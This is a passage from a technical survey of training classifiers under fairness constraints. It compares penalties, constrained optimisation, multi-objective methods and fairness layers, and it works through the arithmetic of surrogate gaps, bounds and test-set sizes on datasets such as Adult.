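| General sigmoid | σ(w·s) | Yes | No | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | 0.26 (w = 10) |
| Smoothed step | ramp with rounded corners | Yes | No | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | 0.20 (μ near 0) |
| Continuous conditional response | ramp of half-width γ | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0.20 (γ = 0.5) |
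| Kernel density estimate | Φ(s/h) | Yes | No | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | 0.24 (h = 0.5) |

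## Penalties, constraints and Pareto fronts as training procedures

A surrogate gives the gap a usable gradient, but training also needs a rule for balancing that gradient against the gradient of the ordinary loss. The simplest rule adds the surrogate gap to the loss with a fixed weight. Another minimises the loss while keeping the gap within a set limit. A third treats accuracy and fairness as separate objectives and looks for models on or near the Pareto front.

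### Adding a weighted penalty

The penalised objective is

cross-entropy + λ · |DEO_g(f)|.

Training on this objective needs no special software and takes hardly any extra time. Choosing λ is difficult because nobody knows in advance which value will produce a gap of, say, 0.05. Practitioners usually train a model for each of several values and measure the true gap on held-out data. Lohaus and colleagues automate this search with SearchFair.

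The search can go wrong because a heavier penalty does not always produce a fairer model. Khatti and colleagues penalised the squared demographic-parity gap on data about US law students, and the true gap sometimes grew as they increased the weight. They attribute this to the optimisation problem, which becomes harder to solve as the penalty comes to dominate the objective.

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, used penalties as a baseline for keeping the difference between groups' average scores within a limit. On 32 synthetic datasets, they chose the smallest λ that met the limit on validation data. With batches of 2,000, the chosen model still exceeded the limit 11 times, and in seven of those cases the gap was about seven times the limit or more. On data about small-business loans, a very large λ kept the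 gap within the limit, but only because the model predicted the same class for every business.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises altogether. Suppose only three models are available:

| Model | Error rate | Gap | Penalised total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 + 0.12λ |
| Q | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.17 + 0.07λ |
| R | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

No model dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. But Q has a lower total than P only if λ is above 0.4, and a lower total than R only if λ is below about 0.14, so no value of λ selects Q. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) states the general rule that a weighted sum finds only the convex parts of a front.

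### Setting a limit on the gap

With a constraint, we state the goal directly as minimising the cross-entropy subject to |DEO_g(f)| ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance. At ε = 0.08, Q is the best of the three models.

Gradient descent cannot follow a constraint by itself, so a common approach turns the constraint back into a penalty whose weight changes during training. This weight is a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each step on the model's parameters, the computer updates it:

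λ ← max( 0, λ + η(|DEO_g(f)| − ε) ),

where η is a step size. The weight rises as long as the surrogate gap exceeds the tolerance and falls once the gap is below it. If the gap is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and η is 0.1, then λ grows by 0.015 in one step. This replaces the search for λ, but the process may never settle. If training always found the best of the three models for the current λ, it would choose P below λ = 0.25 and R above it. P breaks the limit of 0.08, so λ would rise. R has no gap at all, so λ would fall again, and training would swing between P and R without ever reaching Q.

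Khatti and colleagues instead enforce hard constraints with *sequential quadratic programming*. At each step, the computer approximates the loss by a simple quadratic function and the constraint by a straight line, and solves this small problem exactly. Let g be the gradient of the loss, c the amount by which the surrogate gap exceeds the tolerance, and ∇c the gradient of c. In the simplest version, with a single constraint, the step is

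d = −g − m∇c, where m = max( 0, (c − g·∇c) / |∇c|² ).

The quantity c − g·∇c is the predicted excess after an ordinary training step. If it is zero or negative, m is zero and the step is unchanged. Otherwise m is just large enough to bring the predicted excess to zero. Suppose the gap is 0.03 over the tolerance, an ordinary step would add another 0.02, and |∇c|² is 0.1. Then m is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The number m acts as a penalty weight, but the algorithm recalculates it at every step, so nobody has to tune it.

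The experiments limited the ratio between the groups' approval rates rather than the equal-opportunity gap. Constrained models with a sharp surrogate met their limits closely and lost less accuracy than penalised models. The main experiments used the whole training set at every step. On Adult, runs with the smoothed-step surrogate averaged more than six hours on a laptop across the penalised and constrained versions. The limit applies to the surrogate on the training data, so the true gap on new people can still exceed it.

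### MAMO-fair: one direction that improves both objectives

Padh and colleagues built the tanh surrogate into an algorithm called MAMO-fair, which uses neither a fixed λ nor a tolerance. It has two objectives:

ℓ₁ = cross-entropy,

ℓ₂ = surrogate gap + 0.1 · cross-entropy.

Before training starts, the computer records the value of each objective for the untrained network. For every batch, it then does the following:

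1. It calculates the gradients of ℓ₁ and ℓ₂.
2. It divides each gradient by the starting value of its objective, so that an objective measured in larger units does not distort the result.
3. It finds the shortest vector of the form αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the normalised gradients and α is between 0 and 1.
4. It moves the parameters a small distance against this vector.

With two objectives, the best α in step 3 is (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₁ − g₂|², cut off at 0 and 1. For example, if a model has two parameters and the gradients are g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), then α is 4/10 and the shortest combination is (0.2, 0.6). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.4, so a small step against it lowers both objectives at the same rate. The plain sum of the gradients is (1, 1), whose inner product is 2 with g₁ and 0 with g₂, so a small step against the sum would lower only ℓ₁.

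If the shortest combination is zero, no small step improves both objectives at once, and the model is called *Pareto stationary*. When the objectives are smooth, every model on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but so are many models that are not on it.

Padh and colleagues add cross-entropy to ℓ₂ because a constant classifier would otherwise minimise that loss. The added term also keeps training from stopping when the network refuses everyone. At that point the tanh surrogate is flat and its gradient is zero, so without cross-entropy the shortest combination of gradients would put all its weight on that zero gradient, leaving a useless model. Cross-entropy prevents this by giving ℓ₂ a gradient that still points towards better predictions.

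But the weight of 0.1 gives only mild protection. On Adult, a constant classifier that predicts a 24.8% chance of a high income for everyone has a cross-entropy of 0.56, so its ℓ₂ is 0.056. A useful model with a cross-entropy of 0.35 has a lower ℓ₂ only if its surrogate gap is below 0.021.

A single training run produces the whole front. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), Padh and colleagues add the current model to a list unless a model already on the list dominates it. They then select the model closest to the ideal point on validation data. This method needs little tuning, but users cannot request a particular gap because the only compromises available are those the network passed through during training.

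### Other ways to combine the gradients

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, already took the shortest combination of the gradients. Newer rules combine them differently. DualProj averages the gradients and moves the result to the nearest direction that doesn't conflict with any objective. UPGrad adjusts each gradient separately in the same way, then averages the results. Nash-MTL uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the objectives' improvements.

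Hu and colleagues proved one convergence result that covers all these rules. If the objectives are smooth, and each update direction is a weighted average of the gradients and has a non-negative inner product with each of them, training approaches Pareto stationarity at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Rules that do not produce a weighted average need rescaling first. The result still holds if training switches between the rules during a run.

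The guarantee doesn't cover how fair the resulting model is. Hu and colleagues tested the rules on Adult with tanh-relaxed gaps, and the models approached Pareto stationarity, but their equal-opportunity gaps were between 0.54 and 0.62, with accuracies of 75.7% to 79.0%. A constant classifier gets 75.2% accuracy with no gap. The experiment was meant to check the convergence theory, not to produce fair models, but it shows that a method can converge as promised and still remove almost none of the unfairness.

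Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, get a whole Pareto front from stochastic multi-gradient steps by keeping many models at once. They start with five random models and apply several short runs of these steps to each. The runs end at different points because they use different random batches. The algorithm then deletes all dominated models and repeats the process from the remaining ones until it has 1,500 of them or reaches a limit on steps. For comparison, they also train models under a series of evenly spaced limits on a covariance surrogate for demographic parity. Between 70% and 80% of those models are dominated by others.

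### COSMOS: one network for every preference

Ruchte and Grabocka train one network that can behave like many different models, which avoids storing each one. Their method, COSMOS, gives the network an extra input r = (r₁, r₂), the *preference vector*. Its two entries are positive, add up to 1 and are the desired weights on cross-entropy and the surrogate gap. The same applicant can therefore get different scores under different preferences.

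At each training step, the computer draws a batch of people and a random preference vector, and feeds both to the network. It then calculates the cross-entropy L₁ and the surrogate gap L₂ and takes one gradient step on

r₁L₁ + r₂L₂ − κ · cos(r, L),

where cos(r, L) is the cosine of the angle between the preference vector and the vector of losses (L₁, L₂), and κ sets how much it counts.

Ruchte and Grabocka draw the preference vectors from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a distribution over positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameters control where the draws concentrate. With both parameters set to 0.5, as on Adult and COMPAS, extreme preferences such as (0.95, 0.05) are more common than balanced ones. For the credit data, they skew the draws towards cross-entropy because the two losses differ greatly in scale.

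The cosine term is meant to spread the models out, because a weighted sum alone tends to give a narrow front. The cosine is largest when the losses are in the same proportion as the preferences, so different preferences should give different points on the front. But the two terms can conflict. With r = (0.1, 0.9), the weighted sum mainly lowers the surrogate gap, while the cosine is largest when the gap is nine times the cross-entropy. On the three tabular datasets κ is only 0.01, so the weighted sum dominates, and Ruchte and Grabocka found that the cosine term mattered less there than in image tasks.

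After training, one can run the network with 25 evenly spaced preference vectors, measure the accuracy and gap for each, and deploy the network with the chosen vector fixed. On Adult, COSMOS trained in 31 seconds, while ParetoMTL, an earlier method that trains a separate network for each point on the front, took 539 seconds.

Celik and colleagues point out that COSMOS does not guarantee Pareto-stationary models. Their own method, MOSEL, splits the network in two. The first part processes the person's features without using the preference vector, and the second part uses the vector to rescale the result and make the prediction. Both parts are trained on the same loss in one pass, but the second has a smaller learning rate so that the first can keep adapting to it. Celik and colleagues prove that any solution of the resulting two-level problem is Pareto stationary, assuming that one setting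 of the first part is optimal for every preference simultaneously, which a real network may not achieve. On a large set of face images, training with MOSEL took no longer than ordinary training with equal weights.

### Measuring a front by its hypervolume

To compare two fronts, researchers usually reduce each to a single number, its *hypervolume*. With two quantities to minimise, they plot each model as a point and pick a reference point that is worse than every model on both quantities. Each model's point and the reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. It grows when models improve or when new ones fill gaps in the front.

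The size of differences in hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point. With a reference point of (2, 2) for error rate and gap, models P, Q and R together have a hypervolume of 3.70. The constant classifier on Adult, with an error rate of 0.248 and no gap, has 3.50 alone, or 95% as much. With a reference point of (0.25, 0.20), the three models have 0.0169 and the constant classifier 0.0004, or about 2% as much. Ruchte and Grabocka use (2, 2) for cross-entropy and the surrogate gap, so small differences between their hypervolumes can correspond to large differences between fronts. Padh and colleagues give the origin as their reference point, which makes sense only for quantities to be maximised, such as accuracy, because the origin is the best possible point for errors and gaps.

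Celik and colleagues divide the hypervolume by the area between the ideal point and the worst values that any of the compared models reached. For test error and the true gap, the weighted-sum version of MOSEL scored 0.849 on Adult, and COSMOS scored 0.830. Their scores were 0.568 and 0.567 on COMPAS, and 0.922 and 0.905 on the credit data. These differences are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The difference was much larger on FairFace, a set of face photographs, where MOSEL scored 0.701 and COSMOS scored 0.176, because COSMOS produced almost the same compromise for every preference.

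### Why small batches distort the gap

Most of these procedures estimate the gap from a small batch of people at each step, and the relevant groups can be tiny. Khatti and colleagues count 963 women with incomes over $50,000 among the 26,048 people in their Adult training set, or 3.7%. A batch of 512, the size that Padh and colleagues use, contains about 19 such women and 106 such men. If the true positive rate is 0.6 in both groups, the standard error of its estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 19) = 0.11 for the women and 0.05 for the men. The standard error of the gap is 0.12, more than twice the gap of about 0.05 that MAMO-fair reaches on Adult. The surrogate gap is somewhat less noisy because surrogate values vary less than yes/no decisions, but the problem is similar.

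Taking the absolute value turns this noise into a bias. For a model with no true gap, the batch gap averages zero, but its absolute value averages about 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.10, so training still penalises the model. The model can reduce this part of the penalty only by making the surrogate values within each group more alike, which pushes it towards a constant classifier. Squaring the gap has the same effect, because the average squared batch gap equals the square of the true gap plus the variance of the noise.

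The standard error shrinks slowly as batches grow. Reducing it from 0.12 to 0.01 would take a batch of about 75,000 people, more than the Adult dataset contains. With batches of 32, about 30% would contain no high-earning women, leaving that group's rate undefined.

Khatti and colleagues prove that the signed surrogate gap is unbiased if every batch contains a fixed number of people from each group. For equal opportunity, one would fix the number of qualified people from each group. This avoids empty groups, but taking the absolute value of the gap makes it biased again.

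Bendekgey and Sudderth fix this by weighting people by their group's count in the whole dataset and keeping the gap signed. A batch of 512 from Adult contains 19 high-earning women on average, so each gets a weight of 1/19 even if the batch has 12 or 25 of them. The fairness term is then a sum over individuals, like the cross-entropy, and its batch gradient is correct on average. Single batches become noisier, since 25 approved women would give a "rate" of 1.3, but these errors cancel over many steps. Deciding when to stop raising λ still requires measuring the true gap on a larger sample.

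### Fairness layers and finished networks

Troxell and colleagues build the limit into the network with a *fairness layer*, which comes after the last ordinary layer and replaces each batch of scores with the closest batch that keeps the difference between the groups' averages within the limit. Gradients pass through this layer during training, so the earlier layers learn to produce scores that predict well once corrected. On a smile-detection task, one network reached 91.8% accuracy with the layer and 88.8% when they applied the same correction only after training.

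The guarantee applies only to average scores, so the groups' approval rates can still differ. In the lending example, the qualified applicants' average scores are 0.675 in group A and −0.125 in group B. With a tolerance of zero, the layer would lower every score in A by 0.40 and raise every score in B by 0.40, making both averages 0.275. The bank would then approve two of the four qualified applicants in A and three of the four in B. The gap would change from 0.25 to −0.25, which is just as unfair but favors B.

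Equal opportunity is also hard for the layer to enforce on new applicants, because it requires correcting the scores of qualified applicants and the bank does not yet know who is qualified. The layer can still enforce limits that do not depend on the label, if it is given each person's group. When new cases arrive in batches too small to enforce a limit on each batch separately, Troxell and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier that rises after unfair batches and falls after fair ones. They prove that the average batch gap eventually comes within the tolerance.

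*Debiasing Neural Networks using Differentiable Classification Parity Proxies* (2022) proposed two ways to reduce bias in an already trained network without retraining it from scratch. Both use differentiable stand-ins for demographic parity and equality of opportunity. One trains the network a little further (fine-tuning), and the other removes parts of it (pruning). Both often did better than post-processing methods that ignore the network's internal structure. They need the sensitive attribute only for this debiasing step, not for the original training.

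### Tuning, control and the number of models

| Procedure | Main settings | Control over the final gap | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | λ | Indirect, by trial and error | One for each λ |
| Lagrange multiplier | Tolerance, step size for λ | Direct for the surrogate, if training settles | One for each tolerance |
| Hard constraint | Tolerance, sharpness of the surrogate | Direct for the surrogate | One for each tolerance |
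| MAMO-fair | Weight of the added cross-entropy | Choice among the epochs of one run | One |
| COSMOS | Dirichlet parameters, κ | Choice of preference after training | One |
| MOSEL | Dirichlet parameters, two learning rates | Choice of preference after training | One |
| Fairness layer | Tolerance | Guaranteed for average scores only | One for each tolerance |

A hard constraint suits a bank that has to meet a known limit, while COSMOS and MOSEL are better for one that wants to see the possible compromises before it decides. However, choosing the model with the smallest measured gap from a front can make the gap look smaller than it is. Padh and colleagues select their Adult model on 5,000 validation records, which contain about 185 high-earning women, so the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.04. The smallest measured gap among 25 candidates is probably partly due to luck, and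 estimating how much requires a separate test set.

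## When a small surrogate value guarantees a small true gap

Training can bring a surrogate gap close to zero while leaving the true gap almost as large as before. Lohaus and colleagues showed this for several popular surrogates, including the linear one.

### Why the linear surrogate ignores the threshold

Many models add the same constant b, the intercept, to everyone's score, so that f(x) = h(x) + b. Raising b has the same effect as lowering the approval threshold. The linear surrogate compares the average scores of the qualified applicants in each group:

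(average of h in A + b) − (average of h in B + b) = average of h in A − average of h in B.

The intercept cancels, so moving the threshold can change the true gap but never the surrogate. In the lending example, adding b to all eight scores gives:

| b | Approved in A | Approved in B | True gap | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
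| 0.3 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1.1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.80 |

A similar mismatch occurs on real data. Lohaus and colleagues trained a simple model to detect smiles equally well in men and women in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Constraining the linear surrogate to zero during training lowered its value on test data from 0.52 to 0.04, but lowered the equal-opportunity gap only from 0.26 to 0.22. Their own method, SearchFair, reached a gap of 0.01 with a surrogate value of 0.38.

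A small surrogate value is a less reliable sign of a small true gap when the model is flexible. On 1,000 records from Adult, Lohaus and colleagues varied both the limit on the linear surrogate, here for demographic parity, and the strength of regularisation, which penalises complicated models. A tighter limit produced a smaller true gap when regularisation was strong, but had almost no effect when it was weak. In a larger experiment with 10,000 training records, the constraint reduced a flexible model's surrogate from 0.52 to 0.02, but its demographic-parity gap only from 0.21 to 0.20. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by greatly changing a few people's scores, which shifts the group averages but changes very few decisions.

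### SearchFair: steering with the surrogate, stopping at the true gap

SearchFair uses a surrogate only to steer training, and measures the true gap to decide where to stop. For each penalty weight λ, it finds the model that minimises

loss + λ · (signed surrogate gap) + β · (sum of squared weights),

where the surrogate gap is convex and β sets the strength of regularisation. At λ = 0, fairness plays no part in training, and the model favours, say, group A. At λ = 1, the model usually favours group B. SearchFair then trains a model at λ = 0.5 and measures its true gap. If the gap is still positive, the search continues between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise between 0 and 0.5. Ten such halvings narrow λ down to an interval of about 0.001.

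If the gap changes continuously with λ, it must be exactly zero somewhere between the two ends. Lohaus and colleagues prove this continuity under fairly mild conditions. The most important is that the objective is *strongly convex*, meaning bowl-shaped with at least a fixed amount of curvature everywhere. Such an objective has only one minimum, which moves slightly when λ changes slightly. The scores then also move slightly, so few decisions flip, as long as scores of exactly zero have probability zero. The proof also covers equal opportunity.

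The theorem applies to the gap in a whole population. The gap in a sample still changes in jumps, so in practice the search gets close to zero but may not reach it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful model. For demographic parity on Adult, the search ended close to the constant classifier.

### How an unbounded surrogate can break training

SearchFair needs some value of λ at which the gap has changed sign. Bendekgey and Sudderth show that an unbounded surrogate may have no such value, because training fails before the gap changes sign.

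Take a yes/no feature, such as having a particular occupation, and let w be its weight in the score. Let q_A and q_B be the shares of qualified people in each group who have the feature. Let r₁ be the share of *all* people in the data who have the feature and the favourable label, and r₀ the share who have the feature and the unfavourable label. Finally, write g′(−∞) and g′(+∞) for the slopes of the surrogate far below and far above the threshold. Each of the following cases has a critical penalty weight λ*:

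- If q_A > q_B and g′(−∞) > 0, then λ* = r₁ / [g′(−∞) · (q_A − q_B)]. For any λ above λ*, the objective falls without limit as w goes to −∞.
- If q_B > q_A and g′(+∞) > 0, then λ* = r₀ / [g′(+∞) · (q_B − q_A)]. For any λ above λ*, the objective falls without limit as w goes to +∞.

Bendekgey and Sudderth state the theorem for a gap among people with label 0. Using the favourable label instead changes only which people q_A and q_B describe. For features that can take any non-negative value, averages replace the shares. The critical weight for the whole model is the smallest λ* among its features.

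The linear surrogate, whose slope is 1 everywhere, shows why this happens. Lowering w by one unit lowers the score of everyone with the feature by one unit, so the surrogate gap falls by q_A − q_B. The cross-entropy rises by at most r₁, because the model becomes more confident in refusing qualified people. Suppose 10% of qualified people in A and 2% of those in B have the feature, and qualified people in A and B make up 20% and 5% of the data. Then r₁ is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.021, and λ* is 0.021/0.08 = 0.26. At λ = 0.3, lowering w by one unit lowers the penalty by 0.024 and raises the cross-entropy by at most 0.021, so the objective keeps falling even after the model refuses everyone with the feature and the true gap stops changing.

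For demographic parity on Adult, the critical weight is only about 0.066, because of a feature that marks a single occupation. Above that value, the model's average log-likelihood, which measures the quality of its predicted probabilities, collapsed. Accuracy barely changed because only 4% of people have that occupation. Neural networks are more vulnerable because they can learn a feature with a very low critical weight. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a network on the CelebA photographs, the linear surrogate failed almost immediately.

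How the label is coded matters here too. For a gap among people with label 1, the surrogates min(0, s) and log σ(s) flatten out far above the threshold, and their critical weight is at least the fraction of the data made up of qualified people in group A. The critical weight for max(0, s) has no such minimum. If a feature occurs only among qualified people in group B, r₀ is zero, and the objective falls without limit under any positive penalty weight.

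All this applies to the signed gap. Penalising the absolute value keeps the objective above zero, but it also pushes a negative surrogate back toward zero, even though a linear surrogate may have to go well below zero before the true gap closes.

SearchFair therefore cannot rely on finding a change of sign. Its regularisation keeps the weights finite, but they can still grow large enough to ruin the predictions. The algorithm checks the signs at both ends of the search range, and if they match, the user has to choose a wider range or another surrogate. The surrogate that Lohaus and colleagues use in their experiments is safer than the linear one because it applies the hinge to the rewritten gap and so can never fall below −1. Neural networks pose a further difficulty because their loss is not convex and the best model can change abruptly as λ changes.

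A bounded surrogate avoids the breakdown. The tanh surrogate is between 0 and 1 for everyone, so its gap is between −1 and 1, and the objective cannot fall below −λ. Bendekgey and Sudderth make the same point about the sigmoid. But neither function is convex, so SearchFair's continuity theorem does not cover either one, even in logistic regression.

### Convex bounds that no classifier can meet

If the upper bound of Zhang and colleagues is at most ε and their lower bound is at least −ε, the true gap must be within ε of zero. With the hinge, however, no classifier can satisfy both conditions for any ε below 1.

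The hinge max(0, 1 + s) is at least 1 + s, so the upper bound is at least the linear gap plus 1. Its concave counterpart min(1, s) is at most s, so the lower bound is at most the linear gap minus 1. With ε = 0.05, the upper limit requires a linear gap of at most −0.95 and the lower limit requires one of at least 0.95, so no classifier can satisfy both.

Zhang and colleagues derive adjusted limits on the surrogate that guarantee a given true gap, rather than using ε directly, but Lohaus and colleagues found that these limits could be impossible to meet. On a toy dataset, no classifier of the kind they considered met limits that allowed a gap of up to 1.13 in either direction, even though no true gap can exceed 1.

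Bendekgey and Sudderth keep only the upper bound. A sufficiently expressive model can satisfy it, but with the hinge and ε = 0.05, doing so requires the average score in group B to be at least 0.95 higher than in group A. In practice, they monitor the true gap instead of enforcing the bound.

### Surrogate error and people far from the threshold

Because the true gap is the surrogate gap plus the surrogate error,

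|true gap| ≤ |surrogate gap| + |surrogate error|.

Training reduces the surrogate gap, but, as Yao and colleagues stress, nothing in the usual objective controls the error.

With the linear surrogate, people far from the threshold can account for most of the error. In a group of 100 qualified people, one applicant with a score of 10 changes the error by (10 − 1)/100 = 0.09. With the tanh surrogate and c = 3, the same applicant adds almost no error, and the error comes instead from applicants who are narrowly approved. Yao and colleagues found that most people in Adult, COMPAS and a bank-marketing dataset had scores near the threshold, so this error can also be large.

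Yao and colleagues propose to cancel the error by multiplying group B's surrogate values by a balancing factor:

factor = (surrogate average in A − true gap) / surrogate average in B.

In the lending example with c = 3, the factor is (0.63 − 0.25)/0.31, or about 1.24. The surrogate gap then equals the true gap of 0.25, but only for the current model. Training changes the scores, so the algorithm alternates between training and recalculating the factor. In experiments, this made models trained with unbounded surrogates fairer but sometimes made those trained with bounded surrogates slightly less fair.

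### A bound for the tanh surrogate

The tanh surrogate permits a simple bound. Suppose that every qualified person whom the model approves has a score of at least m, where m is positive. Each of them contributes between tanh(c·m) and 1 to the surrogate, so the individual error is between 0 and 1 − tanh(c·m). Refused people contribute no error. Each group's average error is therefore between 0 and 1 − tanh(c·m), and so

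|surrogate error| ≤ 1 − tanh(c·m).

If training also brings the absolute surrogate gap down to ε, the true gap is at most ε + 1 − tanh(c·m).

This condition is demanding. With c = 3, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires m to be about 0.88. If the model turns scores into probabilities with a sigmoid, no qualified person may then have a predicted probability between 50% and 71%. In the lending example, the lowest approved score is 0.1, so the bound at c = 3 is 0.71, although the actual error is only −0.07. The bound is still 0.24 at c = 10 and falls to 0.005 at c = 30.

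A few exceptions raise the bound only slightly. If a share ρ of the qualified people in each group have scores between 0 and m, the bound rises by at most ρ. With c = 3 and m = 0.88, the bound would be about 0.05 if 4% of the qualified people in each group were in that range. A model that assigns many borderline scores will not meet this condition.

Checking the condition after training is of little use, because anyone who has the finished model's scores can count the approvals and calculate the true gap. Lohaus and colleagues raise this objection to a similar condition that Donini and colleagues proposed for the linear surrogate in 2018. A bound of this kind would be more useful if one could enforce it during training.

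As c grows, the tanh surrogate approaches the step function at every score, so for any fixed set of scores, a large enough c makes the surrogate's error as small as one likes. But training fixes c and changes the scores, so this convergence alone doesn't guarantee a small error at c = 3. Suppose the model approves every qualified person in group A with a score of 0.1, which counts as 0.29 at c = 3. In group B, it approves 29% of qualified people, all with very high scores, and refuses the rest. The surrogate gap is zero, but the true gap is 0.71, which equals the bound for m = 0.1.

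A larger c does not remove such cases. At c = 30, the same thing happens if the scores in group A are 0.01. Gradient descent may even move towards these cases unless the cross-entropy loss keeps the scores of approved people in group A high enough.

### A correction to two published guarantees

Khatti and colleagues give a theorem for surrogates that run from 0 to 1 and are symmetric about the threshold, such as the sigmoid and the ramp. If every surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1, for some γ below one half, and the absolute surrogate gap is at most ε, then the true gap is at most ε + γ. They state the theorem for demographic parity, but the arithmetic is the same for equal opportunity, counting only qualified people.

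The theorem's limit on the true gap is too small. Suppose everyone in one group has a surrogate value of 0.8, while in the other group 62.5% have a value of 1 and 37.5% have a value of 0.2. These values satisfy the assumption with γ = 0.2. The group averages are 0.8 and 0.625 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the surrogate gap is 0.1 and the theorem would limit the true gap to 0.3. But the model approves everyone in the first group and 62.5% of the second, so the true gap is 0.375.

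The mistake is in the appendix, where the proof replaces the surrogate φ by 2φ − 1. If φ is at least 1 − γ, then 2φ − 1 is at least 1 − 2γ, but the proof uses 1 − γ. With this step corrected, the same argument gives ε + 2γ.

A more direct argument gives a tighter limit. Let p_A and p_B be the approval rates, with p_A the larger. The surrogate average in A is at least (1 − γ)p_A, because each approved person contributes at least 1 − γ. The average in B is at most p_B + γ(1 − p_B), because approved people contribute at most 1 and refused people at most γ. The difference between the averages is at most ε, so

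(1 − γ)p_A − p_B − γ(1 − p_B) ≤ ε,

which rearranges to

p_A − p_B ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ).

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, the limit is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The gap in the example is also 0.375, so no smaller limit would be correct in that case.

Khatti and colleagues adapted their theorem from one by Yao and colleagues, which gives a smaller limit of ε/2 + γ for the general sigmoid. That would be 0.25 in the example. But the proof by Yao and colleagues assumes a function that passes through the origin and takes opposite values on the two sides of the threshold. It does not apply to the sigmoid, which equals 0.5 at the threshold and is never negative. The function 2σ(w·s) − 1 has the required properties, but its surrogate gap and its distance from full approval are both twice the sigmoid's, so the limit in terms of the original sigmoid is again ε + 2γ.

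The bound of ε + γ holds for the tanh surrogate, with γ = 1 − tanh(c·m). Refused people contribute exactly zero, so the extra term for refused people in group B disappears.

The corrected theorem still supports using sharp surrogates. With ε = 0.03 and γ = 0.01, the true gap is at most 0.04. But a sigmoid with w = 10 satisfies the γ = 0.01 condition only if no one's score is within 0.46 of the threshold. Khatti and colleagues measured the true gap directly, so their experiments do not depend on the theorem.

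### From the sample to new applicants

Even an exact surrogate would control the gap only on the training data. Lohaus and colleagues trained a flexible model on COMPAS with the linear surrogate for equal opportunity constrained to zero. On test data, the surrogate averaged 0.53, compared with 0.46 for the unconstrained model, and the true gap was 0.21, compared with 0.23. They attribute the high surrogate values to overfitting. A reliable estimate of the gap therefore requires a separate test set.

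Its precision depends on the number of qualified people in each group, n_A and n_B. For a finished model and independently drawn people, the variance of the measured gap is

p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ≤ ¼(1/n_A + 1/n_B),

where p_A and p_B are now the true positive rates. Yao and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for demographic parity. By the usual normal approximation, the 95% margin of error is at most

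0.98 · √(1/n_A + 1/n_B).

The smaller group affects the margin most. The table shows how many qualified members of that group a test set needs to keep the margin within a given tolerance when the true positive rates are near 50%. The middle column uses the ratio of high-earning men to high-earning women in Khatti and colleagues' Adult training data.

| Tolerance | Other group extremely large | Other group 5.6 times as large | Groups equal in size |
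|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97 | 114 | 193 |
| 0.05 | 385 | 453 | 769 |
| 0.02 | 2,401 | 2,830 | 4,802 |
| 0.01 | 9,604 | 11,320 | 19,208 |

These numbers are enough only if the measured gap is zero. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the measured gap is 0.03, the margin has to be at most 0.02, and at the Adult ratio the bank needs 2,830 qualified people from the smaller group instead of 453. Higher true positive rates reduce the requirement. If both rates are 90%, the variance is 36% of its maximum, and the bank needs only about a third as many people.

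Yao and colleagues also give a margin that depends only on the total number of records, but it is too optimistic. Khatti and colleagues test on 6,513 records from Adult. If high earners are as common there as in the training data, the test set has about 240 high-earning women and 1,350 high-earning men. The formula based on total records would give a margin of about 0.02 for the equal-opportunity gap, but the margin based on group sizes is 0.07. A measured gap of 0.05 on this test set is therefore compatible with a true gap anywhere from zero to more than 0.10. Even all 48,842 records in Adult, with roughly 1,800 high-earning women, would be too few to guarantee a margin of 0.02.

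## How much accuracy equal opportunity must cost in theory

A bank might have to give up some accuracy to close the gap even if it had unlimited data and could train on the exact gap. How much it must give up depends on how well the features predict repayment and whether the bank may use an applicant's group in its decisions.

### The best fair rule when the bank knows each applicant's group

Let η now stand for the probability that an applicant with given features and group will repay. Approval is the right decision with probability η and refusal with probability 1 − η, so approving the applicant rather than refusing adds 2η − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. Without a fairness constraint, the bank maximizes accuracy by approving everyone whose η is above one half.

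Under the equal opportunity constraint, the best rule still approves the applicants most likely to repay within each group. Suppose the bank approves seven applicants with η = 0.5 and refuses five from the same group with η = 0.7. Each set contains 3.5 future repayers on average, so approving the five instead of the seven leaves the group's true positive rate unchanged, but the expected number of approved defaulters falls from 3.5 to 1.5. The bank therefore only has to choose a threshold for each of the two groups.

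To find them, suppose the unconstrained rule favours group A, and let the bank minimise its error rate plus λ times the gap. Let p_A be the share of the whole population who belong to group A and would repay, and define p_B in the same way. Per unit of population, approving applicants with probability η raises the true positive rate by η/p_A in group A and by η/p_B in group B. The first effect widens the gap and the second narrows it, so approval is worthwhile when

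2η − 1 > λη/p_A in group A, and 2η − 1 > −λη/p_B in group B.

Solving for η gives the thresholds:

approve in A if η > 1/(2 − λ/p_A),

approve in B if η > 1/(2 + λ/p_B).

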